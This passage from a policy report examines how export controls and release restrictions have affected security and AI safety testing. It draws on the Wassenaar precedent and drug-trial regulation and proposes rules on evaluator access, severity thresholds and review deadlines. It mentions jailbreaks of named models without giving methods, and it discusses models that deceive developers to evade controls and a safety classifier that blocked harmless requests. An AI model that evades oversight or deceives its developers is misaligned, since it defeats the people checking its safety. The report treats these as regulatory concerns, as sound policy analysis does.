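Export limits on encryption affected testing indirectly, by adding options that someone had to check. A later control applied to the people who look for flaws. During the Arab Spring, it emerged that repressive governments were using Western surveillance software against dissidents. In 2013, Britain and France persuaded the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 41 states that coordinate export controls, to add "intrusion software" to its control list, as Hinck recounts in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (2018).

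The group defined intrusion software as software that avoids detection or defeats a computer's protections, and that either extracts data or makes a program run instructions supplied from outside. The control covered products that create, deliver or communicate with such software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. The definition also fits much of the proof-of-concept code that security researchers write, so their notes on how to write it could count as controlled technology.

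The United States proposed its version in May 2015. *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), would have required companies to get a licence to send these items anywhere except Canada, with almost no exceptions. The proposal expressly covered proprietary research on vulnerabilities and penetration-testing products, which companies use to find weaknesses by attacking their own networks. BIS also planned to refuse licences by default for anything that could exploit a zero-day, a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about. It estimated that an application would take 58 minutes to fill in, but admitted that it did not know how the rule would affect business. It asked companies whether the rule would harm legitimate testing and how many deemed-export licences they would need.

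Hundreds of researchers and technology companies replied to the draft, mostly with objections. Researchers often report flaws to a shared email address without knowing who will read the message. One objection, which appeared in SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity industry remains concerned over Wassenaar Arrangement*, was that a researcher might have exported controlled technology if a foreign employee opened it. BIS published answers to 32 common questions, but these provoked further complaints, according to the Export Compliance Training Institute's *Cyber surveillance export control reform in the United States update*. The government dropped the draft that July. In 2016 Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker wrote to the industry that the United States would not adopt the 2013 control and would try to change it.

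### HP's withdrawal from Mobile Pwn2Own

Other members, including Japan, had already put the control into their own law. Japan hosted Mobile Pwn2Own, a contest in which people won money by breaking into popular phones. The sponsor, HP's Zero Day Initiative, bought each flaw the contestants used and immediately passed the details to the phone's maker so it could fix the flaw. HP pulled out of the November 2015 contest.

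Jewel Timpe, who managed HP's threat research, told Threatpost that the company could not get licences "in real time", as the contest required. Each handover, from contestant to HP and from HP to the manufacturer, might cross a border within minutes. The organiser, Dragos Ruiu, called the contest the new wording's "first bona fide research casualty" in his announcement, *PacSec (Tokyo Nov 11-12)* (2015). *Pwn2Own loses HP as its sponsor amid new cyberweapon restrictions* (Goodin, 2015) reports that, according to Ruiu, HP's lawyers had spent more than $1 million on the licensing question. Timpe would not confirm the figure.

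This is better evidence than anything available so far on AI developers, because a named manager said that a specific rule had led her company to stop a specific piece of testing. The case also shows that a control can deter testing even when nobody enforces it, since HP acted on its lawyers' advice without being ordered to.

The size of the loss is much less certain. Ruiu planned a smaller contest without HP, and HP expected to return to the sister event in Vancouver because Canada's version of the control was clearer. Childs reported in *Welcome to Mobile Pwn2Own 2017* that by October 2017, two months before Wassenaar's members changed the control, the contest was running in Tokyo with six groups of contestants and over $500,000 in prizes. Trend Micro had bought the Zero Day Initiative by then, so new lawyers may have viewed the same risk differently. There is no count of the flaws that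 researchers reported late, or not at all, because of the control.

### The exemptions of 2017 and the American rule of 2021

American negotiators failed to get narrower wording in December 2016 but succeeded a year later. The controls had broadly covered software "specially designed" to operate or communicate with intrusion software, and members of the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced this with wording about commanding and controlling it. They also exempted two activities from the controls on technology: vulnerability disclosure, which means telling the people who can fix a flaw about it, and cyber incident response, which means exchanging information needed to deal with an attack. The Arrangement's *Summary of Changes to 2017 Lists* records new definitions for both terms.

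Katie Moussouris, who later criticized the June 2026 order, was one of two outside technical experts in the talks. She wrote in The Hill's *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity* that paperwork under the old wording could have delayed the response to an attack such as the WannaCry worm by days or weeks. She called the result progress but not perfection. Hinck noted that the exemptions might not help with legitimate security tools that serve neither purpose. Governments also kept the right to check that people using the exemptions complied.

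The United States did not adopt its own version until October 2021, eight years after the original control. The new rule included a licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, which lets companies send these items to most countries without applying for a licence. BIS made final changes in May 2022 after further public comments, according to KPMG's *U.S. final rule, information security controls of cybersecurity items* (2022). DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) says the exception depends so heavily on the facts of each case that it would be useful for only a narrow set of exports. A large company can pay to find out whether it qualifies, but an independent researcher with a single finding probably can't.

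Much of this applies to AI models. The same agency administers the rules, and deemed exports raise the same difficulty because a person who emails a jailbreak to a developer cannot know the nationality of whoever opens it. The exemptions are also a precedent for protecting AI evaluators based on the purpose of their work.

The procedure was very different, however. Researchers saw the American draft in 2015 and got it withdrawn before it took effect, while Anthropic received a letter that took effect the same evening. Phone owners also have to install an update before a fix protects them, whereas a fix to a hosted model works at once. If a licence requirement delayed a jailbreak report by two weeks, that delay could therefore account for most of the time the jailbreak stayed usable.

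### Drug approval and the growth of trials

Drug approval, the precedent that supporters of licensing cite most, requires a company to produce evidence that its product is safe, which export controls do not. From 1938, American companies had to show the Food and Drug Administration that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in other countries, Congress also required "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from well-controlled studies, including for drugs already on sale.

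When the law required less, companies sold about a thousand products that could not meet the later standard for effectiveness. The agency reviewed 3,443 of those older drug products and had taken final action on most of them by 1984, finding 2,225 effective and 1,051 not effective.

Some large trials took place before the law required them. In 1954, a charity organised a trial of the polio vaccine that involved about 1.8 million American schoolchildren. But polio terrified the public, and most drugs have no charity to organise their trials. The approval rule made controlled trials normal for ordinary products whose makers otherwise had little reason to run them. This suggests that AI developers, at least those that now test little, would test more if they needed results to get permission.

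### The cost of long trials

The time that trials take is itself a drawback. Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams (2015) examined in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* whether companies neglect cancer treatments that need long trials. They combined a National Cancer Institute register of clinical trials with survival records for American patients, sorted by the type of cancer and how far it had spread. The data covered 1973 to 2011.

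A trial that measures survival has to continue until enough patients have died to reveal a difference between treatments, so it takes longest for the patients with the best prospects. Budish and colleagues compare a trial for advanced prostate cancer that took about three years with one for early prostate cancer that took about 18. Patents last 20 years from filing, and companies usually file before trials begin, so a long trial can use up most of the period in which a drug earns money. Companies may also be more impatient than society as a whole.

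As this reasoning predicts, the study found about 9% fewer trials where the five-year survival rate was 10 percentage points higher. This alone does not prove that trial length was the cause, because early cancers might be scientifically harder to treat, or very ill patients might want new drugs more. Budish and colleagues therefore made two further comparisons. The pattern was weaker in publicly funded trials, whose sponsors do not depend on patents. It was absent for blood cancers, where regulators had long accepted a surrogate endpoint, an earlier measurement that stands in for survival. Doctors can see from blood and bone marrow within months whether a treatment is working, so trials can be short even when patients will live for years.

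The study used the blood cancers to estimate what would have happened if trials for other cancers had been equally quick. It put the loss at around 890,000 years of life among Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 alone. The evidence that long trials discourage investment is good, but this total is less certain because it assumes that companies would have responded the same way for other cancers and that their research would have been as successful.

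The companies in the study chose different diseases rather than cutting their trials short. An AI developer under a slow approval rule might likewise test each model properly but prefer small updates that need little new evidence, or delay a model whose dangers take months to assess. The 30-day review window in Executive Order 14409 is much shorter than an 18-year trial, and officials chose its length without reference to any particular test. A survival trial is long because the evidence takes years to appear, so shortening it loses information. A review can end early without that loss if the testers have finished.

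### Surrogate endpoints and AI benchmarks

Surrogate endpoints make trials shorter, but they can mislead. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats often came before sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then tested two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, in patients whose irregular heartbeats the drugs had suppressed. The drugs increased deaths. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking them had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo.

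Drug regulators could discover this because they agreed on what the surrogate stood for. Deaths are easy to count, and a longer trial can show whether an earlier measurement predicts them. AI evaluators have no comparable outcome to count for the dangers that worry governments most. They can't wait for a model to cause a catastrophe, so nearly all their tests are surrogates. A score on a set of hacking tasks stands in for attacks on real systems, and good behaviour in a staged scenario for good behaviour in use.

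Testers can check some of these substitutes against what later happens. OpenAI did this on a small scale when it compared GPT-5.5's rates of misbehaviour in simulation with its rates after release. An approval rule that relied on AI benchmarks would need many more such checks.

Developers can withdraw a hosted model faster than regulators can withdraw a drug. When regulators approve a medicine on a surrogate measure that later fails, patients have already taken it, and withdrawal can take years. The Food and Drug Administration approved Avastin for breast cancer in 2008 because it slowed tumour growth, and revoked that approval in 2011 after further trials found no gain in survival. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 within hours. A regulator can therefore accept quicker and less certain evidence for a hosted model, if someone monitors the model after release. The same evidence would be a weaker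 basis for approving open weights.

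## How to write rules that do not weaken safety evaluation

Seven provisions could limit the damage that release restrictions do to testing. They would let evaluators keep access to restricted models, reserve official action for serious flaws, protect people who report flaws early, and set deadlines for government reviews. They would also require tests beyond cybersecurity, give developers reasons for decisions and a way to appeal them, and free the government's testers from political direction. All of them have drawbacks, and several remove discretion that officials may want in an emergency.

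### The bills, the Californian law and the European code

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals on frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by early December 2026. None had become law by then. Under all three, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up an evaluation system for advanced AI, and the government could block dangerous models. The proposals differ mainly in who does the testing and whether every release needs permission.

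The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive because it sets no federal safety standards. Instead, the government would license private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to assess the largest developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the bill on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026), and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists that version as pending in a House committee. Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor.

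Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require approval before an advanced model is released and would rely on private verifiers. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models against government standards before the companies use them internally or release them.

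California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) does not require AI developers to get permission. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, that the law relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act.

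### A licence exception for evaluators

A nationality limit can exclude a developer's foreign evaluators along with its foreign customers. Export regulators could prevent this with a licence exception for the developer's own evaluators, outside testers who had passed risk-based vetting, and the staff of allied government institutes. Like the 2017 revision of the control on hacking tools, the exception would depend on the purpose of the work. Evaluators would follow a written test plan in a secure environment and report what they found.

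The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) does not count sharing a model with a third party as deployment if the "primary purpose" is to develop or evaluate the model. A developer could therefore share an unreleased model with testers without taking on the duties that come with deployment. But this definition applies only within the act, and the export regulations have their own definitions, so BIS could still require a licence for a foreign tester. To prevent this, Congress would have to write a matching exception into export law or tell Commerce to write one.

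The exception would cost money to run, because someone would have to vet the testers and check their security. If officials wrote it as narrowly as the 2021 exception for cybersecurity exports, small evaluators might need a lawyer to find out whether they qualified.

Companies could also abuse it by calling a limited preview, like OpenAI's for GPT-5.6, an evaluation in order to give favoured customers early access. Claims about "primary purpose" are hard to disprove. It would be easier to check whether the recipient had a test plan, delivered written findings, stayed out of commercial use and lost access when the test ended. A hostile government could still set up an evaluation firm as a front, which is a good reason to keep weights on the developer's own systems by default, even though some foreign testers would then do less thorough work.

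### A published severity threshold

If officials can restrict a model for any flaw, developers have a reason to stop looking for flaws and to block anything that resembles a reported one. If officials published a threshold, developers would know which findings could take a product off the market.

The FRONTIER Act sets its threshold by the size of the harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model doing one of three things: helping with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. Under the bill, the Commerce Secretary could issue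 emergency orders only against an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning one that is present or impending.

The words "single incident" matter because without them, officials could add up thousands of small frauds until they reached $1 billion, and an ordinary flaw in a popular model might qualify. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that an earlier House draft from June, the Great American AI Act, left the words out, although the laws in California and New York had them.

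The bill is less clear about what counts as public knowledge. Help with a weapon counts only if it is "not publicly available". A separate exclusion covers information already available in similar form from a source other than a foundation model. Anthropic defended Fable 5 in June by showing that rival AI models could find the same vulnerabilities. That argument might succeed under the first clause, but the exclusion would not apply, because the rivals are also foundation models. The draft jailbreak severity scale, by contrast, includes other public models in its baseline. Lawmakers have a reason to leave other models out, since developers could otherwise excuse weak safeguards by pointing to a rival's. But they should choose one approach, because a tester can't rate a finding under both.

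If a threshold is based on deaths or damage, a regulator would also have to publish which test results it treats as evidence of a catastrophic risk, because testers see only how often a model completes a simulated attack. This could take a long time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks still had no settled definition of a reportable "critical" incident four years later.

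The government could publish the level of harm that justifies action even when it has good reason to keep the evidence secret. For example, a minor jailbreak may be dangerous because a particular hostile group is already using it, and announcing this could expose an informant. In such a case, the government could show the classified evidence to a judge or a cleared reviewer.

### Protection for early reports

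Protecting people who report flaws early addresses their fear that a finding will be used against them. Developers need this protection when they report their own flaws, and so do the employees, contractors and outside researchers who find many of them.

The FRONTIER Act has a well-designed rule that gives licensed verifiers a reason to report problems. The government must revoke a verifier's licence if models it has verified turn out to be inadequately protected against catastrophic risk. But the verifier keeps its licence if it had identified the problem in a report and recommended adequate corrections, and the failure happened because the developer did not make them.

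The bill also protects tests for deception. A developer must treat it as a critical safety incident if a model deceives the developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens during an evaluation designed to provoke deception. Developers can therefore run these tests freely without creating incidents. But such a test may give the earliest warning, and the government might not hear about it. Developers could report these results separately, on terms that rule out penalties.

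SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees who disclose a catastrophic danger to the authorities, if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. That covers many in-house evaluators but not independent researchers. The European code puts more emphasis on independent evaluators. Its signatories promise not to retaliate legally or technically against those who test in good faith and follow responsible disclosure rules.

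Protecting developers from fines would achieve little by itself. The maximum penalty under the FRONTIER Act is $1 million per violation per day (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). The bill's strictest duties apply to companies with revenue of more than $5 billion over three years, or about $4.6 million a day, so the daily fine for one violation would be at most about a fifth of such a company's daily revenue. Suspending its main product could cost much more. A useful rule would therefore also give a developer that promptly reports a flaw a fixed time to repair it before any suspension, unless the flaw is above the severity threshold.

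This protection should cover only the act of reporting, so that officials could still penalise a developer that had skipped required tests or hidden a flaw it knew about. Otherwise, a company might release a poorly tested model, report its flaws the next day and claim protection.

Liability law can help or hinder safety evaluation. A developer that fears negligence suits has a reason to keep poor test records, since good ones could help prove negligence. Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If that means liability regardless of fault, test records would add little to a victim's claim, and developers would have more reason to find dangerous behaviour before release.

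### A fixed review clock

A developer that doesn't know how long a review will last may shorten its own tests to protect its launch date. A fixed time limit removes that uncertainty if the rule also states when the period starts, what can pause it and what happens when it ends. Executive Order 14409 sets a 30-day limit but leaves the total wait open-ended.

The result of a missed deadline affects both sides' behaviour.

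| If the agency misses the deadline | Main danger | Likely effect on testing |
|---|---|---|
| The developer may release the model | The public gets a dangerous model that officials only partly tested | The agency must set priorities, but a developer may gain by answering its questions slowly |
| The model stays blocked | A harmless model waits because the agency lacks staff | The agency can test thoroughly, but developers may cut their own tests to save time |
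| The developer may offer hosted access but not publish the weights | Customers use a model that officials are still testing | Testing continues, and the developer can still repair or withdraw the model |

Under one proposal for mandatory testing by CAISI, developers could release a model if CAISI did not finish its tests in time. The Institute for Security and Technology argues against this automatic release because the testing requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with every frontier release.

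An agency with enough staff to run two 20-day reviews at once would quickly fall behind if four models arrived on the same day. It would finish two reviews on day 20 and the other two on day 40. Under a 30-day deadline, the last two models would get half the planned tests. Launches come in clusters, as on 22 September 2026, and CAISI's budget is small, so a deadline without more money would often force officials to approve models they had not properly tested.

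Limited hosted access is the best of the three results for most models, because the developer can quickly withdraw them. It is a poor result for a model that might act against its developer's wishes, since even limited use gives it chances to do harm. For those models, the agency should be able to extend the review once, for a stated period and with written reasons. The review period should also pause while the agency is waiting for information from the developer. Otherwise a company could submit an incomplete package and wait for the deadline to pass.

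### Tests beyond cybersecurity

A rule can name every danger developers must assess, to keep them from neglecting those outside cybersecurity. The FRONTIER Act does so through its definition of catastrophic risk, which includes biological weapons and loss of control. The Act would also require large developers to use their test results to decide whether to deploy a model or use it internally. The European code requires signatories to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

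Many safety organisations support testing models before internal use. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked for mandatory independent evaluations and more scrutiny of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally". The SAFE AI Act would require these tests. It would also let CAISI require companies to set and obey limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, and to keep meaningful human oversight of AI research. The narrower Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI to track how well AI systems develop their successors without human help, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides.

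Requiring more tests takes more specialists, computing power and time. The FRONTIER Act limits this burden by company size. Its publication and audit duties apply only to companies with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years. Licensed verifiers assess only those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending. This spares small laboratories, but they can also build dangerous models. The bill also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the regulator may raise that threshold but not lower it. If training becomes more efficient, a dangerous model could fall below the threshold, and only Congress could change the law to cover it.

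A list of tests in a statute may also become outdated, and developers may learn to pass the tests without making their models safer. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* therefore recommends licensed verifiers over detailed technical standards in law. Under the bill, a verifier must explain how its methods will keep pace with the technology, and it loses its licence if those methods become obsolete. But if developers can choose their verifier, they have a reason to choose a lenient one. The regulator could assign verifiers instead, or a second verifier could repeat a random sample of tests and publish any large differences.

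### Reasons, appeal and equal treatment

A company that receives a largely unexplained order, as Anthropic did in June, doesn't know which test to run again or what result would satisfy officials, so it may reasonably spend its time lobbying instead. A better rule would require officials to state in writing which flaw they acted on, what evidence they had and what would end the restriction. It would also require them to try the technique that exposed the flaw on comparable models from other developers, so that a company would not lose its product over a weakness its rivals shared.

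The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act promise "strong government oversight and due process" in Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The FRONTIER Act requires the regulator to follow the ordinary rulemaking procedure of publishing a draft and considering public comments. This procedure helps when the regulator sets general criteria, but it doesn't guarantee a hearing for a company that receives an emergency order.

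An appeal also has to be quick. Anthropic has been replacing its Fable models every two or three months, so a court case that took a year would usually end after the model was out of date. A judge could first decide within days whether the restriction should stay in force, and hear the full case later.

Officials would have to spend time on written reasons and comparison tests during an emergency. They may also have classified evidence that they cannot show to the company. American courts already examine secret evidence in private in some national security cases, and lawyers with security clearances could see it on the company's behalf. This is less fair than an open hearing because the developer's engineers, who might be the only people able to spot a mistake in the evidence, would not see it. A rule could reduce the problem by separating the technical finding from the intelligence behind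 it. Anthropic's engineers, for example, needed the prompts and transcripts but did not need the government's intelligence about who might use them.

### An evaluator free of political direction

Good reasons and deadlines are of little use if testers expect trouble for reporting an unwelcome result. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes staff at CAISSI (CAISI's new name) reporting informally to a White House office. The story relies on unnamed sources and gives no example of a changed finding, so it is evidence of a route for political pressure, but not of biased tests.

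Informal reporting is worrying even if nobody abuses it. A tester who briefs the White House before finishing a report may learn what answer officials hope for, and outsiders can't check a conversation that leaves no record. Developers may also hesitate to share embarrassing results if they don't know who will see them.

Congress could give the evaluator a director with a fixed term, its own budget line and the right to publish findings without clearance, apart from classified details. It could also require officials to record contacts about a pending evaluation. Most importantly, it could separate the people who test a model from those who decide whether to restrict it. Under Executive Order 14409, the National Security Agency helps both to test models and to decide whether to restrict them.

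None of the three federal proposals clearly does this. The FRONTIER Act puts in charge an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Commerce Secretary appoints. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, mainly criticises the bill for doing so little to establish the office that would implement it. The bill requires private verifiers to show that they are independent of the AI industry, and the government's auditors would report on this each year. But the Under Secretary can grant and revoke verifiers' licences, so a verifier could be fully independent of Anthropic and still worry about offending Commerce. Expert panels would advise on licences, which might make an unjustified revocation harder to defend.

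The SAFE AI Act would give government evaluators the widest access, which would make CAISI's independence more important. Meanwhile, the White House is extending its role without a statute. Hashim and colleagues report that its AI task force, SI Force, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. This may add useful testing, but auditors hired to meet a White House deadline could also feel answerable to the White House.

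An elected government has a legitimate claim to decide national security questions, and an evaluator that answers to nobody could block a useful model or miss a dangerous one. The evaluator should therefore reach its findings independently, while the government decides what to do about them. A president or Commerce Secretary could overrule the evaluator but would have to do so openly, with the finding on record.

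### What each text contains

The table shows how fully each of the five texts includes the seven provisions. A dash means that neither the sponsors' announcements nor Hashim and colleagues' comparison mentions such a provision.

| Provision | FRONTIER Act (July) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft | SB 53 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exception for evaluators | Partly: sharing for evaluation is not deployment | – | Partly: government evaluators work inside companies | No | Partly: independent evaluators get access |
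| Severity threshold | Yes: over 50 people or $1 billion | – | Partly: emergency orders need "serious and immediate danger" | Yes, for disclosure and reporting only | Partly: developers set their own levels |
| Protection for early reports | Partly: for verifiers | – | – | Partly: for employees | Partly: for outside evaluators |
| Fixed review clock | No general approval step | – | – | No approval step | No approval step |
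| Tests beyond cyber | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reasons, appeal, equal treatment | Partly: public rulemaking | – | Partly: sponsors promise due process | Partly: the state must sue to collect a penalty | Partly: a public statute sets the AI Office's powers |
| Politically independent evaluator | Partly: private verifiers, licensed by Commerce | Partly: private verifiers | No: government evaluators under Commerce | No government evaluator | No: the AI Office is part of the European Commission |

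Testing for risks beyond cybersecurity is the most common provision, and export exceptions for foreign testers are the rarest. A time limit on reviews matters most for the MONITOR Act, because it is the only one that requires approval for every advanced model. SB 53 and the European code avoid many of the distortions because neither lets a regulator block a release by withholding permission. For the same reason, neither would have stopped a developer from launching a dangerous model.

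### The June 2026 case under a better rule

Suppose a rule with the first four provisions had been in force when Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials could have suspended a model only for a flaw rated CJS-3 or CJS-4, the top two of the five levels on the draft jailbreak scale. (In reality, nobody had published the scale by June.) Evaluators would have kept their access during a suspension, and a developer that disclosed a flaw promptly would not have been penalized for it. Officials would have had seven days to rate a reported flaw and could have suspended the model as soon as they confirmed a high rating. If they missed the deadline, the model would have stayed on sale until they rated the flaw.

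| Date | What happened | What would have happened under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic launched the models and disclosed a partial jailbreak by UK AISI | The disclosure protects Anthropic from a penalty and starts a seven-day clock |
| 10–11 June | The models stayed on sale | CAISI and UK AISI compare results and begin to rate the jailbreak |
| 12 June | Officials told Anthropic of Amazon's finding and barred foreign nationals, so Anthropic shut off both models | Officials send Anthropic the prompts and transcripts, and a second clock starts. The models stay on sale |
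| 13–15 June | The models were unavailable | Testers try Amazon's prompts on easy and hard vulnerabilities, and on weaker models |
| 16 June | The models were unavailable | Officials must rate UK AISI's jailbreak |
| 17–18 June | The models were unavailable | Tests of Amazon's technique continue |
| 19 June | The models were unavailable | Officials must rate Amazon's finding |
| 20–29 June | Some American organisations regained Mythos 5 on 26 June | If both ratings are low, customers notice nothing. If either is high, the models are suspended while Anthropic and all its evaluators work on a fix |
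| 30 June–1 July | Commerce lifted the controls, and Fable 5 returned | After a high rating, the models might return at about this time |

If Anthropic described Amazon's finding correctly, the finding would have rated CJS-0 and would not have justified taking Fable 5 away from customers for 19 days. Anthropic would also have had less reason to rush out a classifier that blocks harmless programming requests more often. If Fox Business was right that the technique unlocked the model's full cyber abilities, testers would probably have confirmed this within days, and a suspension would have followed. But attackers would have had up to seven more days to use the technique than they actually did.

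UK AISI's jailbreak is the harder case. It worked on a range of single questions and sometimes got the model through several steps of malicious work, so it could have scored high for breadth. It was also difficult to develop, and the institute kept the details confidential, which would have lowered its total score. Officials might reasonably have rated it CJS-2 or CJS-3. With the higher rating, the rule would have spared Anthropic a fine, but its models would still have been suspended over a flaw it had disclosed itself. A developer in the same position would therefore still have some reason to keep quiet.

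The exception for evaluators would have helped whichever account was right. Anthropic's foreign staff could have worked on the fix, and UK AISI could have finished the jailbreak it was developing at launch. Officials would also have had to staff the tests over a weekend, which might have been difficult for an agency of CAISI's size.

### What a regulator should record

A regulator can't tell whether its rule weakens testing from the number of flaws that developers report. A fall could mean that models have become safer or that developers have stopped looking. It should collect records that separate the two:

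- hours of testing on each model, by type of danger and by who did the work
- testers who lost access or waited for it, with the reason and the length of the delay
- who found each serious flaw, on what date, and when officials heard about it
- tests that a developer planned but cancelled or shortened
- differences between the version that evaluators tested and the version customers received
- the share of harmless requests that safeguards blocked before and after an official action
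- the agency's missed deadlines, and decisions that went against its evaluators' findings.

The regulator could also measure how hard a developer searches with a method ecologists use to count animals. The developer gives the regulator a sealed list of the flaws it found in a model. An independent team then searches the same model without seeing the list. Suppose the developer found 20 serious flaws and the outside team found 15, of which 10 were on the developer's list. The developer had already found two-thirds of what the outside team found. If it also found about two-thirds of all the serious flaws, the model has about 30 (20 × 15 ÷ 10).

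Now suppose that a year later the developer lists only 10 flaws in its new model, and the outside team again finds 15, of which 5 are on the list. The estimated total is still 30 (10 × 15 ÷ 5), but the developer's share has fallen from two-thirds to one-third. Its shorter list reflects a weaker search rather than a safer model. Estimates from such small numbers are rough, so the regulator would need to combine results from several models. The method also assumes that the two teams search independently. If both miss the same difficult flaws, it underestimates the total.

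All of these records need a baseline from before the rule takes effect. Singer and colleagues note that SB 53 was meant to generate evidence for later policy, and California could collect some of these figures now. Most of the federal SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider the act's biggest problem, given how fast AI is advancing. If Congress keeps the delay, the regulator could use it to record how developers test before they need its approval.
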